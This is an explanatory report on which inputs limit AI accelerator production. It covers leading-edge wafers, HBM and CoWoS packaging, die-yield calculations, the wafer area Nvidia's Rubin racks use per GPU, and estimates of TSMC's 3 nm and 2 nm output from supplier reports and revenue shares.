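# Leading-edge wafer capacity as a limit on AI accelerators

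## What an accelerator is made from, and what it means for one input to bind

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and other examples are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each is a package of several chips. One or more large logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Every accelerator needs three scarce inputs: logic dies from the most advanced production lines, HBM, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

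The input that holds back production can change from year to year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, judged that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. In 2026 the main accelerator families began moving to the 3 nm lines of one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. In March of that year, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argued that the supply of logic wafers had become the dominant constraint. That claim is hard to test, partly because people in the industry use "bottleneck" for several different conditions.

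### From silicon wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, on which a factory makes many copies of a chip at once. The factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive polymer, projects the pattern of one layer onto it with ultraviolet light, develops the polymer and then etches or treats the silicon left bare. Advanced logic takes 80 or more such passes, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. For the finest layers the fab uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm instead of the older 193 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, in a single exposure. This reticle limit caps the size of a die, the piece of patterned silicon cut from the wafer. The logic die of Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after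 accelerator of 2023, is close to the limit at 814 square millimetres, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023).

The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in 2021, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated, that making a wafer takes up to 1,400 process steps and an average of 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced wafer. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for the next machine. A fab could shorten the queues by running fewer wafers, but that would reduce output, which would make a shortage worse.

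Fine needles then touch the contacts of each die on the finished wafer to test it, and a database records which dies work. The yield is the share of dies that the manufacturer can sell. A saw separates the dies, and the manufacturer discards the failures. The owner can also store the tested wafers before sawing, as a stock known as a die bank.

HBM comes from three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make it by stacking dies of DRAM (ordinary working memory) on a base die that controls them, with vertical wires running through the silicon. In the generation that Patel and colleagues describe, a stack typically has eight memory dies and a data path 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for a DDR5 memory module. The connections must be only millimetres long to keep power use down, and they are too dense for a circuit board to carry, so HBM needs special packaging.

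TSMC's method, which nearly all leading accelerators use, is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, set out the sequence for its main variant:

1. TSMC makes an interposer wafer, which has wiring but no transistors.
2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on it, and an oven melts the solder that connects them.
3. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies.
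4. TSMC grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, which uncovers the vertical connections on its underside.
5. A saw cuts the wafer into packages, and each goes onto a substrate that links it to a circuit board.

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month because interposers are also made on wafers. These wafers are separate from the ones that carry 3 nm logic, so the two counts should not be added together. Epoch AI notes that a failed package also wastes the working logic die and memory inside it.

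After a final test, the accelerator goes onto a board in a server, alongside host CPUs and network switches. Some of these supporting chips now compete with accelerators for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Vera CPU and NVLink 6 switch among the products on TSMC's 3 nm lines.

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator uses up its logic input about 16 weeks before shipment and its packaging input about 8 weeks before, with the HBM in hand before packaging begins. For its quarterly dataset, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks for logic, within a range of 8 to 14, counted from when the wafer is complete. That period covers one to four weeks of testing and dicing, then roughly eight weeks of packaging, assembly and final test. Before that, a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so one that enters the line at the start of January becomes a finished accelerator in June or July. Even if the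 fab had idle machines, a new order would take about half a year to produce accelerators, unless there was part-finished stock to draw on.

### Nodes, foundries and the position of TSMC

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names once roughly matched a physical measurement, but "3 nm" no longer gives the size of any particular part of a transistor. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are commercially labelled "4 nm" chips, yet Epoch AI places them in TSMC's 5 nm family, N5. N5 is followed by N3, N2, A16 and A14. Each family has variants. The first version of N3 had poor yields and cost too much, and Chiam and colleagues say wider adoption began with N3E, a version with far fewer EUV layers. "Leading-edge" here means the 3 nm and 2 nm families.

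Designers move to a new node because it fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. During TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that A14, due in volume in 2028, should run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. It should also fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area.

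Nvidia, Google and Amazon do not own fabs. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and for leading-edge work that foundry is nearly always TSMC. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication at about 90%. Its share is smaller in broader markets. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC has 72.5% of foundry revenue across old and new nodes, with Samsung second at 5.9%. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in 2026, using the research firm IDC's still wider definition of the market.

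Time and money explain much of the concentration. Wei told investors that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years, and TSMC budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. Customers' design costs also contribute. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* estimates that designing a chip costs about $540 million at 5 nm, compared with $175 million at 10 nm. A designer who wants a second foundry has to adapt the chip to a different process, which repeats part of that cost. Samsung and Intel still compete with TSMC, and according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2 nm devices on the market before TSMC did. However, having a product on sale does not mean that either company can supply large volumes of wafers for other companies' accelerators.

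### The smallest of three numbers

Suppose that every accelerator is identical and that demand is unlimited. The number that the industry can build in a month is then

accelerators = min( W / w, P / p, H / h )

Here W is the number of leading-edge wafers available for accelerators that month, and w is the small fraction of a wafer that one accelerator uses, including losses. P and p are the same quantities for packaging, and H and h for HBM. The binding input is the one that would raise the number of accelerators built if it alone increased.

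Some invented round numbers show how this behaves.

| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 10,000 | 1/20 of a wafer | 200,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 12,000 | 1/10 of a wafer | 120,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,200,000 | 8 stacks | 150,000 |

Packaging binds, limiting output to 120,000 accelerators. Doubling the supply of leading-edge wafers to 20,000 provides enough for 400,000 accelerators but leaves output unchanged. Adding 1,000 CoWoS wafers, about 8%, yields another 10,000 accelerators. At 15,000 CoWoS wafers, packaging and memory each allow 150,000 accelerators, and beyond that more packaging raises output only if HBM supply also increases.

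At such a tie, neither input binds by the strict definition, because output rises only if both inputs are increased. Sensible planning pushes the supply chain towards such ties. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, since packaging capacity beyond that supply would sit unused. Epoch AI calls logic wafers, packaging and HBM all "binding physical constraints", which fits a looser sense of binding, in which several inputs are scarce together and a large increase in output needs more of each.

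The formula also needs two qualifications. W is only the part of TSMC's output that goes to accelerators, so it can grow without any new machines if phone makers take fewer wafers. And an input binds only if demand exceeds the smallest of the three numbers. Demand comfortably met this condition in 2026. According to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), Wei told reporters in June that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply.

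### Full, expensive, short or binding

A production line can run at full capacity without being the limit on accelerators. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, and Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year. On a full line, making more wafers for one product requires new machines, better productivity or another customer to give up some of its wafers. Those extra wafers would become extra accelerators only if there were enough packaging and memory. It is safer to infer from spare capacity that wafers are not the limit. In mid-2023, TSMC's N5 lines, which made the H100, were less than 70% used, so Patel and colleagues could rule out wafers as the limit on that chip.

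It is hard even to tell from outside whether an input has slack. An analyst can subtract what the known accelerator designers consumed from total supply, but Epoch AI warns against reading the remainder as idle capacity. It may be other companies' consumption, stock held somewhere in the supply chain, or error in the estimates.

Cost is also a poor guide to which input binds. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers spent $52.1 billion on accelerator components in 2025, of which HBM accounted for $31.5 billion, or 60%, and logic for $7.0 billion. Spending on memory is high in part because each accelerator carries so much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, more than double the H200's 141 GB. Whether an input binds depends on the value of one more unit, which economists call the shadow price. In the example above,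 an extra CoWoS wafer is worth ten more accelerators and an extra logic wafer is worth nothing, whatever the two cost. Contract prices settled a year ahead may not track these values at all.

Shortages can also fall on particular buyers. In September 2026 TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple held most of it, while Amazon's chip unit had gained 3 nm wafers. If those wafers came from another accelerator designer, that designer went short but total accelerator output hardly changed. Output could rise if the wafers came from phones, provided that HBM and packaging kept pace. TSMC has considerable influence over who waits, and supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) said the company had become more explicit about its bargaining power.

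Broadcom, which helps Google build TPUs, is another example. In December it needed more wafers from TSMC, but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also lists optical components, circuit boards and packaging among its constraints. Any of these can delay finished hardware when the silicon is ready, so strictly the minimum should include a term for each.

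Statements by executives need the same care. In January 2026 Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). The companies were comparing chips with electricity, whose supply they had planned years before. TSMC sells both wafers and packaging, and the remark doesn't distinguish between them, so it is consistent with either being the binding input.

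### How stocks hide a shortage

The formula describes a single month with nothing in storage. W / w should also include dies stored from earlier months, which can keep output up long after wafer production has fallen behind. Suppose that in the example the supply of new wafers drops to 4,000 a month, enough for 80,000 accelerators, while the die bank holds enough dies for 400,000. Packaging still allows 120,000 a month, so the bank shrinks by 40,000 a month and output stays level for ten months. Output then falls by a third in the eleventh month, which is when someone tracking only shipments would first see the wafer shortage.

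Nvidia built such a bank in 2023. It ordered H100 wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC stored them until there was enough packaging capacity, as Patel and colleagues describe. TSMC filled lines that would have stood idle, and Nvidia got a somewhat better price.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend accelerators from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) credit this stock with sustaining production through 2024 and 2025 while the Chinese foundry SMIC struggled to ramp up production. By September 2025 they expected SMIC to have caught up and memory to become the limit. Their forecast for 2026 applies the minimum formula. Logic capacity would have been enough for more than 5 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators, but the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply only about 2 million HBM stacks,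 enough for 250,000 to 300,000, so they forecast output of about 300,000.

Dies and HBM can be stored for later use, but when a CoWoS line sits idle for lack of dies, that packaging capacity is lost. Finished accelerators can also pile up. Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, probably because it hoped to get export licences for China. Making those chips had already used wafers, memory and packaging, but sales figures for 2025 did not include them.

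## How many leading-edge wafers one accelerator needs

In the minimum formula, w is the fraction of a leading-edge wafer that one accelerator uses. Nvidia's Rubin is the main source of new demand for 3 nm wafers in 2026. Under mid-range assumptions, the compute dies in one Rubin use about a fifteenth of a wafer. Including its share of the CPUs and network chips in the rack raises that to about a tenth, and figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis imply closer to a sixth. Much of the spread comes from yield, which TSMC does not publish.

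### From wafer to good dies

Dies are rectangles and a wafer is round, so some of the silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The expression divides the wafer's area by the die's area, then subtracts the partial dies around the edge. Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes a 3 mm ring at the edge, so d is 294 mm.

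Nvidia has not given an area for Rubin's dies, but it describes them as "reticle limited" and says the two-die package has 336 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* estimates around 800 square millimetres per die. With that area, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 candidate dies per wafer. A die that filled the 858-square-millimetre reticle would give 57.

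Some of the candidates fail. A stray particle or a flaw in the patterning can ruin a die, and engineers measure the quality of a production line by its defect density, D₀, the average number of defects per square centimetre. If defects fell independently of each other, the share of dies without one would be e^(−A·D₀). Real defects cluster, which helps, because several then land on the same die and spare its neighbours. A lecture in UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing* illustrates this with a wafer of 22 chips: 12 survive when the defects are spread out, and 17 survive when they are bunched. The usual formula that allows for clustering is the negative binomial model, which the US Semiconductor Industry Association adopted for its 1997 roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest:

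Y = (1 + A·D₀/α)^(−α)

Y is the yield, and α is a cluster factor that gets smaller as defects bunch together more.

TSMC has released few absolute values of D₀. AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* reported 0.09 defects per square centimetre for the 7 nm node three quarters after volume production began, and a lower rate for N5 at the same stage. For N2, TSMC said only that the defect density was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same point in development, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. These reports make 0.1 a reasonable middle value for a large die on a mature production line, with 0.05 and 0.2 as low and high values. The table is based on an 800 square millimetre die, an α of 2 and an assumed 5% loss of finished parts in packaging.

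| Defects per cm² | Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Pairs of dies | Two-die accelerators after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69% | 43 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 51% | 32 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 31% | 19 | 10 | 9 |

Yield depends less on α than on D₀. With no clustering, the yield in the middle row would be 45% instead of 51%.

In these yield calculations, one defect ruins a die. That is too pessimistic for processors made of many identical blocks, because designers include spare blocks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera CPU, for instance, has 91 cores on the die and is sold with 88. If spare blocks could absorb half the defects on a GPU die, a line with 0.10 defects per square centimetre would have the same yield as one with 0.05, and each wafer would give 20 accelerators instead of 15.

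Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. For Rubin, that range means 15 to 25 accelerators per wafer. Uncertainty about the die's size matters much less: going from 800 to 858 square millimetres reduces the number of good dies by about 12% at the middle defect density. Packaging losses are also fairly small. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging method, and somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L, the version used for Blackwell. It warns that its die sizes and yields are estimates from public specifications, analysts and the press, so an error in them would change the wafer count.

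Epoch AI estimates how many wafers a given number of accelerators requires by dividing that number by the candidate dies per wafer (adjusted for the number of dies in each accelerator), the die yield and the packaging yield. A million Rubins would require about 67,000 wafers at the middle defect density, and 40,000 at an 85% yield.

Large dies waste more of a wafer than small ones because they lose more area at the edge and are more likely to contain a defect. AnandTech describes a defect density below 0.5 per square centimetre as usually good. At 0.5, a die of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, would yield 64%, while an 800 square millimetre die would yield 11%. At 0.10, a wafer holds about 557 good dies of the smaller size, or 16 pairs of the larger. One Rubin, which uses a pair of the larger dies, therefore takes as much wafer capacity as about 35 phone chips,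 although it has only 16 times the area of one.

A designer can avoid part of this loss by dividing the processor into smaller dies. AMD's MI350X spreads its computing over eight small dies. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, a die of 100 square millimetres would have a yield of 91%. Dividing the processor also requires more connections between dies, which take up area, use power and make the package harder to assemble.

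### More silicon in each package

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs were already close to the reticle limit by Hopper, the generation of the H100, so the company could add much more logic to an accelerator only by adding dies. Blackwell has two. Rubin also has two, but it moves much of the input/output circuitry onto small separate chiplets, which leaves more room for computing on the large dies. Chu and colleagues put the increase in transistors from Blackwell to Rubin at 60%.

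| Nvidia generation | Node | Compute dies per package | Compute-die area, mm² | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 4N, N5 family | 1 | 814 | In use since 2022 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 4NP, N5 family | 2 | about 1,600, estimated | Shipping |
| Rubin | N3P | 2, plus I/O chiplets | about 1,600, estimated | Ramping up in 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra, original plan | N3P | 4 | about 3,200, estimated | Reportedly cancelled |
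| Rubin Ultra, reported new plan | N3P | 2 | about 1,600, estimated | Due in 2027 |
| Feynman | A16 | Not announced; stacked dies | Not announced | After Rubin Ultra |

Rubin is Nvidia's first data-centre GPU made on 3 nm wafers. The die count for its successor, Rubin Ultra, is unsettled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU with 1TB* describes a tray Nvidia showed of the four-die version, with a terabyte of memory on each accelerator. Soon afterwards, in April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported that foundry planning assumed two dies because a four-die package would have covered 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relays SemiAnalysis's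 account, which attributes the change to "manufacturing execution concerns", and notes that the information is unofficial.

The change halves the silicon in each accelerator but does not necessarily reduce the number of wafers needed. Wccftech reports that Nvidia intends to recover the lost performance by putting two packages of two dies each on the board. The board would then use the same four dies, and so the same wafer area, but they would count as two accelerators instead of one. This is consistent with TrendForce's report that TSMC's overall wafer starts remain unchanged. In 2025 Nvidia called the Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, but by the end of the year it had gone back to NVL72, counting packages. A forecast in "GPUs" is therefore hard to convert into wafers without knowing whether it counts dies or packages.

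In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) expect the Feynman accelerator to use A16, custom HBM and hybrid bonding, which joins dies face to face, one on top of another. Stacking dies could let an accelerator use more leading-edge wafer area without a wider package. How much more depends on the number of dies, which Nvidia has not announced, and on which layers of the stack use A16.

The other large designers are making the same move to newer nodes. The table combines node assignments from Epoch AI and Chiam and colleagues.

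| Designer | Earlier part | Newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v6, 5 nm | TPU v7, N3E; the v8 variants stay on N3 |
| Amazon | Trainium2, 5 nm | Trainium3, N3P |
| AMD | MI350, 3 nm | MI400, with compute dies on N2 and supporting tiles on N3 |

AMD's MI400 needs wafers from two leading-edge families, N2 and N3. For a product like this, the minimum formula needs a separate term for each node, because extra N2 wafers cannot make up for missing N3 tiles.

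### Why wafers can outrun accelerators

Suppose a company replaces a million H100s a year with a million Blackwells. At equal yields, it needs twice as many N5-family wafers. If it then moves to Rubin and ships 50% more accelerators, it needs three times the original number of wafers, all from N3 lines, which previously supplied none of its GPU wafers.

That switch of node explains much of the sudden rise in demand for N3 in 2026, because accelerators' use of N3 could grow many times over without their number growing as much. TrendForce expected AI to take 36% of 3 nm capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. Nvidia's own switch is gradual. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outship Rubin throughout 2026, and according to TrendForce's April report, Nvidia was shifting some of its wafer starts back towards Blackwell. An average for "an Nvidia GPU" in 2026 therefore mixes two node families,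 and only part of it applies to N3.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled because the mix shifted to more powerful parts. If the older parts in that mix were 5 nm TPUs, Google's use of N3 wafers grew by more than 65%. The doubling in computing power doesn't measure wafer use either, because a better design gets more computing from the same silicon.

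### The rest of the rack

Rubins mostly ship in racks. Chu and colleagues list 72 Rubin packages in each VR NVL72 system, along with 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink 6 switch chips, which let all the GPUs exchange data directly. Vera's main die is reticle-sized and made on 3 nm, and according to Chiam and colleagues, its smaller chiplets also use a 3 nm process, N3P. Every two GPUs therefore come with a CPU die as large as one of the GPU dies.

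A Rubin rack also has twice as many switch chips as a Blackwell rack, because Nvidia doubled the bandwidth between GPUs while keeping the capacity of each switch the same. Nvidia also doubled the number of ConnectX-9 network adapters per GPU. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and eight adapters in its front modules, so a full rack of 18 trays has 144 of these adapters.

Nvidia has not published areas for the switch or the adapter. The switch is a single die, so it cannot exceed the reticle limit, and 400 to 800 square millimetres is a plausible range. The adapter's area is a guess, at 100 to 200 square millimetres. Its node is also less certain than the switch's, though Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most of Nvidia's networking chips would be on 3 nm by the end of the year.

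| Chip | Number in a rack of 72 GPUs | Assumed area each, mm² | Area per GPU, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin compute dies | 144 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Vera compute dies | 36 | 800 | 400 |
| NVLink 6 switches | 36 | 400–800 | 200–400 |
| ConnectX-9 adapters, if on 3 nm | 144 | 100–200 | 200–400 |
| Total | | | 2,400–2,800 |

On these assumptions, the rack uses 1.5 to 1.75 times as much leading-edge silicon per accelerator as the accelerator alone. Without the adapters, the range is about 1.4 to 1.5. The total leaves out Vera's chiplets and the I/O chiplets in Rubin's own package, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The ratio should not change much with Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, which Patel and colleagues describe as holding 144 GPUs, 72 CPUs and 72 switches, again half a CPU and half a switch per GPU. Tom's Hardware reports that Kyber has been delayed to 2028.

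Some chips near the GPU are not made on N3. BlueField-4, which handles a tray's traffic with the outside network, reuses the CPU die from Nvidia's previous generation, which predates the move to 3 nm. Nvidia's new LPU, a chip for fast text generation, uses a design licensed from the start-up Groq. Each LPU is close to the reticle limit in size, and a rack holds 256 of them, but Samsung makes them on its 4 nm lines and they carry no HBM, so Nvidia can add LPUs without using any of its N3 wafers. That would change with the planned LP40 version, which Patel and colleagues expect to move to TSMC's N3P.

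### Links between racks, memory base dies and CPUs for agents

Outside the rack, Ethernet switches join thousands of GPUs into a cluster. Chiam and colleagues place both Nvidia's Spectrum-6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 on N3, but these switches add little N3 die area per GPU. A Spectrum-6 chip has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and each Rubin GPU needs eight. In a network with two layers of switches and no loss of bandwidth between them, every GPU lane occupies three switch lanes, so one chip serves about 21 GPUs. Even if the main switch die were 800 square millimetres, it would add under 40 square millimetres per GPU.

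Optical signal processors could add more area. These chips clean up the signal in the transceivers at both ends of a fibre link, and the Rubin generation starts to use 3 nm versions. In the same two-layer network, if all the links are optical, each GPU's 1.6 terabits per second passes through a transceiver four times. Every 50 square millimetres of processor needed at that speed would then add 200 square millimetres per GPU, half as much as the Vera CPU adds.

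The base die under each HBM4 stack is also a logic chip. Epoch AI uses a footprint of 11 by 11 mm for a stack. If the base die fills that footprint, the eight stacks on a Rubin have 968 square millimetres of base die, which is more than the area of one of the GPU's compute dies. HBM4 suppliers have so far made base dies on processes older than 3 nm, so these dies add nothing to N3 demand and the table omits them. Custom HBM could change this because it lets an accelerator designer put some of its own circuits in the base die, and those circuits benefit from a newer node. Eight base dies on N3 would raise the leading-edge area of a Rubin-like accelerator by up to 60%.

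AI agents add demand for CPUs beyond the one that Nvidia supplies with every two GPUs. An agent runs programs, searches files and calls other software, and most of that work happens on CPUs. Patel and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, also needs CPUs to run simulations, execute code and check outputs in parallel. Nvidia offers a rack of 256 Vera CPUs to meet this demand.

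The 256 Vera compute dies in a CPU rack, at 800 square millimetres each, total about 205,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 115,000 for all the GPU compute dies in an NVL72 rack. One CPU rack for every eight GPU racks would add about 360 square millimetres per GPU, and one for every four would add about 710. No published figure shows which ratio operators will choose. Cloud companies can also use other CPUs, but that would not necessarily reduce demand for 3 nm wafers, since Amazon's Graviton is also made on 3 nm, according to Patel.

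### Checking the estimate against published conversions

One wafer makes nine or ten Rubins at 2,400 to 2,800 square millimetres per GPU, assuming a 51% die yield and a 5% packaging loss on the GPUs, compared with 15 when counting the GPU alone. The actual number would be slightly higher because the smaller chips would have a better yield than the large dies.

Two figures from SemiAnalysis are lower. Patel estimated in the interview that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm and 6,000 of 5 nm. The number of GPUs in a gigawatt depends on the power setting the operator chooses, since Rubin has default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Nvidia specifies 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site that uses its MaxLPS power-management system, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Nvidia also says MaxLPS allows up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget,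 so a gigawatt site without it might hold as few as 286,000. Patel's estimate therefore implies between five and seven Rubins per 3 nm wafer. Chiam and colleagues' calculation of what TSMC could make from wafers that phone companies give up implies about six and a half Rubins per wafer, or about 14 TPU v7s. The two figures agree, but they are not independent, because they come from the same firm and probably from the same model.

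Six and a half Rubins per wafer is hard to explain if SemiAnalysis is counting only the GPU, because the die yield would be about 22%, far below the 50% that Epoch AI treats as the bottom of the range. SemiAnalysis is more likely to be counting the whole system. Even then, either the yield is between 32 and 37%, or the system has more than 1,000 square millimetres of 3 nm silicon per GPU that the table doesn't count. Low yields are plausible in the first year of a reticle-sized product, and the optical processors, chiplets and extra CPUs could account for the missing silicon.

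A million Rubins need about 67,000 wafers for the GPU dies alone, 98,000 to 114,000 by the rack estimate, and about 155,000 by the SemiAnalysis conversion. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm output by the needs of the GPU alone could therefore overstate the number of working Rubins by a factor of more than two. If SemiAnalysis's figure reflects poor early yields, it should fall as production matures, and the same number of wafers would produce more accelerators. If it reflects supporting chips, better yields will help less, and a growing need for CPUs could raise it again.

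## How many 3 nm and 2 nm wafers TSMC makes

TSMC probably sold 160,000 to 185,000 N3 wafers and roughly 40,000 N2 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. Both numbers are inferences, because TSMC publishes its total shipments and each node's share of wafer revenue, but not capacity or output by node.

TSMC's shipment totals are little help in estimating its 3 nm and 2 nm output because they cover all its lines, old and new. It shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller wafers by area as fractions of a 300 mm wafer, and another 4.17 million in the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). The average wafer sold in 2025 brought in roughly $7,300, and a 3 nm wafer costs about three times that. Since 3 nm accounted for 24% of the year's wafer revenue, it made up something like 8% of the wafers.

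Outsiders therefore estimate leading-edge output in two ways. Newspapers and analysts collect figures from TSMC's equipment and materials suppliers, which TSMC tells about its planned capacity so that they can prepare. The other method is to divide revenue by an estimated wafer price. The first method relies on unnamed sources and the second on estimates of unpublished prices, so their errors have different causes and each can be used to check the other.

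### Capacity, starts, shipments and annual output

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a line's machines can process in a month under the factory's planning assumptions. Wafer starts are the wafers that actually enter the line. Shipments are the finished wafers sent to customers three to five months after entering the line, and annual output is the number shipped in a year.

News reports often substitute one of these quantities for another. According to the Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), Wei said on the October 2026 earnings call that annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported the same remark as a doubling of annual output. Capacity and output differ on a line that is still filling up.

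Multiplying a December figure by twelve to get the year's output is another common mistake. A line that ends the year at 180,000 wafers a month has an annualised rate of 2.16 million. If it began the year at 125,000 and grew steadily, it started only 1.83 million wafers during the year. It shipped fewer, since the wafers started in the last months were still in the fab on 31 December.

### Figures from suppliers and analysts

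*TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean report of 14 September that relays Taiwan's United Daily News, has the fullest set of numbers. It gives N3 and N2 capacity up to mid-2027, based on plans TSMC had shared with suppliers. TechNode adds a figure for N3 in the second quarter of 2026, also from supply-chain sources. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gave year-end targets for both nodes. The same week, the investment firm Wedbush published estimates, which 钛媒体's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片* (2026) reports as wafer starts instead of capacity.

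The newest and highest figure comes from 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, which reported on 28 September that TSMC was now aiming for 120,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It attributed this target to Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek raising their bookings by 10 to 20%. The market had previously expected 90,000 to 100,000 by then, and 110,000 to 140,000 in 2027.

| Date the figure applies to | N3, wafers a month | N2, wafers a month |
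|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 (정) | – |
| First half of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter (TechNode) | 50,000–60,000 starts (Wedbush) |
| Early in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 starts (Wedbush) | over 80,000 starts (Wedbush) |
| End of 2026 | 180,000 (정) | 90,000 (정); nearly 100,000 (TechNode, Wedbush); 120,000 (董) |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 (정) | 110,000 (정) |

The N3 figures agree well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the sources are not all independent. TechNode's August article and 董's both rely on Taiwan's Economic Daily News, which belongs to the same group as the United Daily News. Several of these reports may also come from the same few suppliers.

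All the entries for the end of 2026 and later are forecasts or targets. Even the range for the second quarter of 2026 spans 15,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's figures imply six and a half Rubins per wafer, so that range is equivalent to almost 100,000 Rubins a month, if all those wafers went to Rubin and there were enough memory and packaging.

### Revenue by node, and what a wafer costs

The revenue check uses the node shares that TSMC reports each quarter. The first-quarter figures come from the company's press release, reposted by SemiWiki (2026). The last two columns convert the shares into dollars, assuming wafers account for 90% of revenue. TSMC also earns money from packaging, testing and making masks, and in Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), management said that advanced packaging alone was approaching 10% of revenue.

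| Quarter | Total revenue, $ billion | 5 nm share | 3 nm share | 2 nm share | 3 nm wafers, $ billion | 2 nm wafers, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 35% | 28% | – | 8.5 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 36% | 25% | – | 8.1 | – |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 33% | 30% | 3% | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 28% | 33% | 8% | 13.9 | 3.4 |

The 5 nm share of revenue fell by eight percentage points between the first and third quarters because revenue from newer nodes grew, while 5 nm revenue stayed close to $12 billion a quarter. The 5 nm figures also include Blackwell's wafers, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* points out.

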